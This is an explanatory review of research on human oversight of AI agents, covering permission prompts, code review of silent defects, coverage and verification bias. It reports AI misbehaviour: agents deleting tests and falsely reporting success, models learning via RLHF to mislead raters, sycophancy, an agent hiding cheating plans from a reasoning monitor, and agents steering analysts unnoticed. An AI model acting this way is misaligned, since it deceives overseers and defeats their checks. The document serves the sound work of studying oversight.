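Players missed `npm run analyze` more than any other threat, approving it 64.7% of the time. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent a report to an outside server. Across the three threats of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code. Most of them probably judged the command by its familiar name and did not read the log.

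Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused to let the agent clear out a folder of generated files 45% of the time and change an internal software source 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

A low-prevalence effect would explain the gap between the testers and the players. If the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users did, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, they would have caught 65% of the dangerous commands, almost exactly the players' rate, and refused 35% of the harmless ones. On these assumptions, the two groups could have been equally good at recognising dangerous commands, with the testers needing much more evidence to refuse one.

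But almost everything else differed too. The players were warned about threats, had a time limit and a score, and saw different commands. They were also looking for threats, while the testers were busy with another task. Inattentional blindness could therefore explain the testers' misses just as well. Wauters could test the effect of prevalence by showing some players a threat only once in 50 commands. At about ten commands per run, 20,000 such runs would still contain around 4,000 threats.

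The game also shows why a decline over time is hard to interpret. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats toward the end, whether their runs were long or short. Wauters suggests that they may have grown tired, but may also have rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

Faults were also common in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People with no background in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of those 7 and refused 5.9% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of 0.7. If the 3% assumption is roughly right for Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants were both better at telling the cases apart and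 readier to refuse, so prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The actions may have been easier to judge than shell commands because Yan's prompts described each one in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money involved.

Some approvals in Yan's experiment were deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was away.

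Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% when people answered every prompt. People had approved most of the ones that went ahead. They were not stricter when they had fewer prompts, although 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue. Some participants may have felt that their rules already protected them.

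### What developers say they check

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about prompts. Of these, 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Yet 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That extra care should protect people against the kind of command that most of Anthropic's testers approved. Either people read much more carefully when they have something at stake, or they overestimate how carefully they read.

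Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review approval prompts carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code later does not replace reading the prompt, because a command that deletes data or copies a password may leave no trace in the code.

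Developers gave the least scrutiny to actions that reached the internet or outside services, which 36% often approved without close review. The figure was 21% for access to passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who inspected "diffs", line-by-line displays of what an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

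Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. People who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

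Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general. The answers are also self-reports. Approving an action without close review is often reasonable, and a developer who does so for the hundredth test run of the day has probably lost nothing. The comparison between careful and less careful code reviewers is the stronger result, since both groups answered the same questions.

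### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let the agent run and step in when they see a problem more often than new users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.

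Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and emphasises that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but it rises by only four percentage points.

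An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but not what share of the agent's mistakes they noticed. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, which offer more occasions to interrupt, so their interruption rate could rise even if they watched no more closely. People who have kept using the product for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

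In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interrupting seems to serve mainly to keep the agent on course. It suits mistakes that develop over several minutes and can still be corrected. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public API were irreversible. An interruption usually comes too late for irreversible actions, such as the command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database.

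## Reviewing work that an agent has finished

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wait until an agent has finished to review its work. Waiting lets developers run the code as well as read it. Silent defects, which trigger no error and pass the visible checks, are the hardest faults to catch.

An agent's own report can make a fault harder to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one, deleted it, and then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

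### Six short programming tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects to measure how often people find them. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most with intermediate Python skills, completed six tasks each. In each task they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before handing in the work, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

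The researchers controlled what the agent produced, so that each participant received correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and a visible failure in two, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes in the same room | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
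| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

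Because the range is so wide, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The same people would have done much worse on a set with more defects like the one in the Conflicts task.

The low-prevalence effect can't explain these misses, because the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks. Low stakes may have contributed, as one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked a serious one more. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so we can't calculate how well participants told correct code from faulty code.

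### Where the reviews broke down

In the Billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version also ignored refunds. If a member pays £100 and gets it all back, the correct total is zero, but the faulty function returns £100. A test with a £100 charge and a cancelled £40 charge is sensible because it checks a real requirement, but it wouldn't reveal the defect, since the correct and faulty versions both return £100. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its code, wouldn't necessarily reveal it either.

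Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each review got. Their counts for all six tasks can be arranged by where the review ended:

| How the review ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
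| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in some other way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than the compulsory checks, so few of them were idle. But in 29 of the 43 failures, they never tested a specific risk. One participant mostly copied the instructions into a message and asked the agent to handle edge cases. Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. Both may have believed they had checked the work, although they had left the agent to decide what could be wrong with it.

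One of the more successful reviewers noticed that the example supplied for the Tags task had no tags that differed only in capitalization. The reviewer wrote a test with such tags, and it failed. The useful step was to ask which requirement nobody had tested yet.

Five participants ended their reviews with the evidence in front of them. This resembles a radiologist's decision error, but it made up a much smaller share of the failures here than decision errors did in the X-ray studies. The true share may be larger, because the records don't capture how many people silently read the faulty line and thought it was fine. In four other reviews, the participant noticed the fault but failed to repair it. Counting those as catches would raise the catch rate from 39% to 45%.

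### Signs of a careful review

Reviewers' confidence was little help in recognising a good review, which matters to an organisation that can't test every reviewer. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect.

Time on the task was a better sign of whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. But the five-minute gap overstates how much longer they spent looking, because people who found a defect also had to repair it and test the repair. Billing had the shortest average time and the highest catch rate, while people spent longer on Conflicts and nearly all missed the defect. If every review had to last ten minutes, some reviewers would probably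 spend the extra time checking the wrong thing.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. A person's rating may therefore be informative when compared with that person's other ratings. However, participants rated themselves after the task, when anyone who had just fixed a defect had good reason to feel thorough.

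Typing was a poor measure of effort. In successful reviews, people spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that flags people as inattentive when they stop typing could flag the better reviewers.

Dissanayake and colleagues also had participants wear eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Across the whole group, people's eyes stopped less often per minute in successful reviews. Among the 16 people who had one success and one failure, their eyes stopped more often in the successful review, so the group result probably reflected differences between people. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successful reviews from failures. These analyses used averages over a whole task, which could hide a brief moment of close attention to the faulty line.

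Programming skill predicted success at fixing silent defects, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 20 professionals who used one agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they completed less as a result.

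These results favour choosing reviewers who could do the work themselves. They give less support to choosing people because they use agents every day.

### After a visible failure

In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before the experiment, one person recalled that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist. The person said that discovering this "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The experiment could test whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next task.

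Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each task. They suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's attention and that one success was enough to relax it again.

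The evidence is thin, as the paper acknowledges. The 11 tasks came from six people, and each was the last task of its round, when people may have been in a hurry to finish. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. Its overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 successes, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.14.

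Fading attention also probably doesn't fully explain the 1 in 11. If extra care had simply worn off, people should have returned to their usual catch rate. That rate was roughly 39%, based on the 14 of 36 silent defects that participants fixed when the defects came before the visible failure in a round. The 1 in 11 is far below this, so something else, such as chance or the order of the tasks, was probably involved. A visible failure may well make people more alert for a while, but we can't tell from this experiment how long that lasts.

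There is more data on the change between the first and second halves of the experiment. After three tasks, participants saw the results of their work, including any defects they had missed. Their success with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, though they were no more likely than before to make additional checks. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect the tasks contained traps.

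No comparison group did the tasks without seeing these results, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The improvement still contrasts with the low-prevalence experiments, where feedback made people more reluctant to report a target. Here, many people found out from the feedback that they had just missed something. Average confidence hardly changed, even among people who had learned that their confidence was misplaced.

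### Where a fault sits in a change

Each task in *Looks Fine to Me* involved one function. But an agent can change dozens of files at once, and the reviewer then has to divide attention among them. Developers usually submit such a set of changes as a "pull request", which colleagues review before it becomes part of the main code. Popular review tools list the files in alphabetical order.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's place in the list affects how likely reviewers are to find a defect in it. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five files of similar length, without telling them that two of the files contained defects. Roughly half the participants saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw those two files in the opposite order.

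One defect was a boundary error. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so level 2 customers got no discount. Reviewers found this defect in 34 of 56 cases (61%) when its file came first and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other defect was a missing `break`, a command that stops the program from continuing into the next case. Reviewers found it in 52% of cases when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance.

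The reviewers had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which is consistent with less attention to the last file. Afterwards, about three quarters of the reviewers said a defect's position had not influenced whether they found it.

The experiment also bears on whether finding one fault makes a reviewer miss another. Twenty-six people found both defects, and about 25 would have done so if the two finds had been unrelated. This shows no sign of the interference that psychologists see when people search pictures. Some interference could still be present but masked, because good reviewers tend to find both defects.

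Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for how much code had changed and whether the file was a test. But comments are only a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and find nothing to comment on.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for effects of file order on later bug fixes across 330,343 pull requests. It counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to it was part of a bug fix. The share of such files rose from 56.7% in first place to 61.5% in thirtieth. The difference is small, and the measure is crude. It labels more than half the files as buggy, partly because the sample contained only files that somebody changed again. The files were also in alphabetical rather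 than random order, so those near the end may differ in kind from those at the beginning.

The experiment is therefore the better evidence that position can cause a miss, while the project data suggest that position has a modest average effect on software. Many reviewers also don't follow the list; Rahman and colleagues cite research in which reviewers departed from alphabetical order in 44.6% of cases, often by starting with the largest changes or the tests. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) examined alternative orders, including one that puts the largest change first.

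The size of a change had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%, so a file with a 20% chance of getting a comment in a two-file change would have a 9% chance in a twelve-file change.

However, smaller changes did not have fewer later bugs. By the same crude measure, more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files had a hidden bug, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and 59% in changes of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers make many small changes to files that already cause trouble. Neither explanation supports splitting an agent's work into the smallest possible pieces.

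Fregnan and colleagues moved a defective file from first place to last by renaming it. An agent names the files it creates, so its choice of names can affect, even by accident, which files a tired reviewer reaches last.

### Paying attention without being independent

A reviewer can also attend closely to a decision and still provide no independent check on it. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that separates this problem from inattention better than studies of planted defects can. Fifty analysts trained in estimating cause and effect worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether to extend the programme to all farms or end it.

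On the way they faced four choices, each with two defensible answers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield for each dollar of operating costs
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all members' farms or only those enrolled in the programme
- whether to weight farms by production or count them equally

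A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that answer honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

They chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The coin flip's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. But the four earlier choices fed into that recommendation. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from only the answers the agent had favoured on those choices, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation.

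Inattention doesn't explain this well, because the analysts later recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when justifying their choices. Yet only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Some analysts engaged very little. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before they had stated one. Many probably had no opinion yet and started from the agent's view.

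The most informative cases are therefore those where an analyst had already considered the question and taken a side. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed with them, and 7% of the time when it agreed.

The trial has no catch rate because neither answer was wrong, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument isn't necessarily a mistake. But a coin flip decided which answer the agent argued for, and judging by these figures, most analysts would have agreed with it either way. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of which answer is better. If the agent had favoured an answer for a bad reason that its arguments did not reveal, the analysts' approval would have been weak protection.

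The trial used one task with invented data, and the agent had instructions to take sides. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. None of this is likely to account for a gap as large as 86% against 50%, but specialists working on a familiar problem might defer less.

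Being more suspicious of agents in general would have a downside. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of analyses done without the agent, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The analysts had good reason to trust the agent's technical work, but its skill in writing a correct analysis gives it no special authority over what the cooperative ought to measure.

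The problem remains when nobody tells an agent which side to take. In a separate check, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 20 teams each consulted that agent on a choice between two equally good methods, and followed its preference as often as these analysts did, about 17 would choose the same method. Readers of their reports would see a strong consensus among experts and hardly any mention of the agent behind it.

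## What happens to actions that nobody evaluates

The analysts in Anthropic's trial at least considered each choice before agreeing with the agent. Nobody looks at most of what agents do. Coverage, the share of an AI system's actions that anyone examines, limits how many harmful actions people can stop and what an organisation can find out about the ones they didn't stop.

### Five steps to a catch

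For a person to catch a harmful action, software has to record it, and the person has to open the record, look at the action, recognise the harm and do something about it. The chance that all this happens is a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(opened | recorded) × P(looked at | opened) × P(recognised | looked at) × P(acted on | recognised)

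Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A reviewer opens 5% of the actions at random and recognises half of the harmful ones among them, and nothing goes wrong at the other steps. On average, the reviewer catches 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 harmful actions and misses 9.75. There is a 78% chance that the reviewer reads 500 actions and catches none of the harmful ones.

| Change | Expected catches | Expected misses |
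|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| Recognises every harmful action opened | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Opens 10% of actions | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Opens 50% of actions | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Opens every action | 5 | 5 |

Doubling either the share of actions opened or the recognition rate doubles the catches. But recognition can double only once, from 50% to 100%, while the share of actions opened could rise twentyfold. Opening the record therefore has the most room for improvement because it is the weakest step.

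Opening more actions takes time, which the reviewer may not have. At one minute per action, the review takes 500 minutes. At two minutes per action, the reviewer could open only 250 actions in that time, and even perfect recognition would produce no more than the original 0.25 catches. At 30 seconds each, the reviewer could open 1,000 actions and would catch more than originally as long as recognition stayed above 25%. Quick reading is therefore better when the harm is easy to see, but a 30-second look might never reveal harm that depends on another file, as with the command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's database.

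Coverage, the share of actions a reviewer opens, equals the chance of opening a given harmful action only if the reviewer chooses at random. If harmful actions tend to be in files that reviewers skip, a reviewer who opens 5% of all actions may open 1% of the harmful ones. With a good way of choosing, the same reviewer can open more than 5% of them.

Harmful actions may also resemble each other. If all ten in the example come from one repeated mistake, and catching one prompts a search that finds the rest, the reviewer has a 22% chance of finding all ten. The expected number found rises from 0.25 to about 2.2. If the ten mistakes are unrelated, catching one does not help the reviewer find the others.

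The first step can fail even when a log exists. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that agent software often doesn't record which effects on outside services have already happened. They also searched the logs of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, the team of five agents. In 26 of those runs, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

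Wang and colleagues studied how errors spread by having an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response removed the error.

These results make the last step look hopeless, partly because Wang and colleagues chose 95 runs that had all failed, which excluded any run that an agent had rescued. The results also concern agents checking agents. People did better in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants who recognised a silent defect went on to fix it in 28 of 32 tasks.

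### More output than anyone can read

How low coverage falls depends on how much agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company, which develops Claude, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, adds that this figure excludes agents that run entirely on their own. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

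Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department, and dividing eight hours by each shows how much someone could read in one full working day:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share readable in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
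| Marketing and communications | 12 | 67% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 31% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 19% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

Reading all of it would take non-technical employees as a whole half the working week, and engineers and researchers more than ten working weeks.

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose. Checking code or a log takes longer, so an engineer would cover less in eight hours than estimated. But much of the output probably doesn't need to be read, such as drafts that the agent replaced a minute later. An engineer who reads the right 2% might see most of the actions that could do lasting damage, but we can't tell from the word counts whether anyone does.

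Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and that infrastructure staff had the highest share, 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) describes the 22% as a share of employees' time, but one session may take ten minutes and another a whole afternoon, so the share of time could be different. Some meta-work also consists of writing instructions for agents, so 22% overstates the share of sessions spent on checking.

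Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. This is plausible, but the 80% is weak evidence for it, because an agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets an answer at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours even if its user was never short of attention. The reading times are stronger evidence, because no change in working habits would let an engineer read for 424 hours in a week.

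Agents' requests also do little to help people decide where to look first. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger. Hochstein links this to an older principle in automation research, that a machine can be a good teammate only if it can track what the person is doing and needs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, warns that oversight can become saturated before people can intervene.

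All these workplace figures come from one company, which sells the agents and has adopted them more thoroughly than most. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, since Anthropic was expected to list on the stock market soon. A report that staff can't keep up with their agents also implies that the agents are very productive. Other companies probably have fewer agent hours per employee today, but even a tenth of the engineers' output would take 42 hours a week to read.

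### Error rates from the actions people examine

An organisation that examines few actions can still estimate how often its agents go wrong, but the estimate depends on which actions it examines. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only some patients receive the definitive test, and the result of an earlier test influences which ones do. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they have little information on how many men below it have cancer.

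Researchers often overlook verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The same thing can happen with an agent's log. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are faulty. Screening software flags 500 actions, 40 of them faulty, and reviewers judge all 500 correctly. Of the 9,500 unflagged actions, they investigate only 95 that users complained about and find five faults. Their figures now look like this:

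| | Among the 595 actions examined | Among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are faulty | 7.6% | 1% |
| Software's catch rate | 89% | 40% |
| Software's false alarm rate | 84% | 4.6% |

Every figure in the middle column is badly wrong, even though the reviewers made no mistakes. The agent appears much less reliable than it is. The software appears to catch nearly every fault, because most of the faults it missed are in actions nobody opened. It also appears to raise far too many false alarms, because nobody counted the thousands of harmless actions it correctly did not flag. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pattern for medical tests. When doctors verify only positive results, they overestimate the test's sensitivity and underestimate how well it identifies healthy people.

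The estimated fault rate can also be too low. Suppose the reviewers instead open the 500 actions that the agent mentions in its closing summaries. If agents tend to mention what went well, those actions might contain only two faults. Reviewers who recognise half the faults they see would find one and report a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure.

If reviewers discard their false alarms, the direction of the error depends on two factors:

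measured fault rate = true fault rate × concentration × recognition

Concentration is the fault rate among examined actions divided by the fault rate among all actions, and recognition is the share of faults in the examined actions that reviewers identify. In the summary example, these are 0.4 and 0.5. The estimate is too high if their product is above 1 and too low if it is below 1. An estimate can be right by accident, for example when faults are twice as common in the examined actions and reviewers miss half of them. Choosing actions at random brings concentration to 1 on average but doesn't change recognition, so the reviewers in the example would still report a fault rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%.

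Underestimating how often faults occur can reduce coverage further. In the formula for how often to check a continuously running agent, the best interval grows with the square root of the time between faults, so an overseer who believes faults are a fifth as common as they are will wait about 2.2 times as long as they should between checks. Checking less often also makes the underestimate harder to discover.

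Statisticians can correct for verification bias if they know something about the cases that nobody checked. A widely used method by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes estimates the fault rate among unflagged actions from the ones that reviewers examined. The method would fail with the 95 actions that drew complaints, because these are more likely to be faulty than other unflagged actions. Applying the fault rate among those 95 to all 9,500 unflagged actions would give 500 faults instead of the actual 60, and would put the software's catch rate at 7%.

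A random sample of 95 would be representative on average, but too small. More than half the time it would contain none of the 60 unflagged faults, and the estimated catch rate would be 100%, when the true rate is 40%. A sample with one fault would imply 100 unflagged faults and a catch rate of 29%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* found through simulations that the corrections are inadequate in this situation.

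Organisations may also judge the unflagged actions by a weaker standard. In a study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray examination, and the doctors judged the other 74 by whether evidence of a clot appeared later. A company does something similar when it counts an agent's action as sound because nobody has complained. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that when two groups get different checks, the error can go in either direction. In software, relying on complaints probably makes the agent look better than it is, because silent defects produce no error for anyone to complain about.

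This affects one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings. According to the Korean summary, engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But engineers usually reverse code after noticing something wrong with it. If they noticed 60% of the faults in their colleagues' code and 30% of those in agents' code, equal rates of reversal would mean agents' code had twice as many faults. Wilmers and colleagues do not report either percentage, so the finding is compatible with equal quality but can't establish it.

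### What training rewards

Unnoticed faults can also influence how the next model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The raters can judge only what they notice, so training can reinforce faults they miss.

Suppose an agent can't convert one of a set of tests. If it says so, raters give it 7 out of 10. If it deletes the test and reports success, they give it 10 when they don't notice and 0 when they do. If they notice with probability q, hiding the failure earns an average score of 10 × (1 − q), which is higher than 7 whenever q is below 30%. Raters who catch only a fifth of such deceptions would therefore unintentionally train the agent to deceive them, but they would discourage deception if they caught half.

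Training favours overlooked faults that make the work look better or save effort that nobody would have seen. It neither penalises nor rewards a fault that doesn't affect how good the work looks, such as an obscure security hole.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

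In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answers. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and by 18 for programming. Some of the faulty programs passed the tests that people tended to write, and the code became harder to read. More time might have helped the evaluators, but people who rate thousands of answers can't spend long on each.

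In April 2025, this kind of problem reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other test results looked good.

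The same difficulty arises when software replaces the human rater. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read an agent's written reasoning and penalise it for planning to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the agent still cheated but no longer revealed the plan in its reasoning, so the monitor caught it less often. A fall in measured faults after training can therefore mean that the agent makes fewer of them, or that the remaining ones are harder to find.

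### What "approved" proves

When an action causes harm, investigators may look for the person who approved it. A log entry marked "approved" shows that somebody gave an answer, but that person may not have read the action, understood it or been shown the file that made it dangerous.

Figures from permission prompts suggest that a log entry marked "approved" is weak evidence that an action was harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers approve 86% of the harmful actions, like Anthropic's testers, and 97% of the harmless ones, roughly the rate for Claude Code's users. About one in 1,130 approved actions is then harmful, which is barely lower than the rate before review. If reviewers approved only 10% of the harmful actions, the figure would be about one in 9,700, and approval would be much stronger evidence that an action was harmless.

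More detailed records are mostly useful for showing that a review did not take place. An approval half a second after a long command appeared is good evidence that nobody read it, as is one engineer's approval of a week's output that would take 424 hours to read. But a two-minute delay does not prove that the reviewer read the command, because they may have been doing something else.

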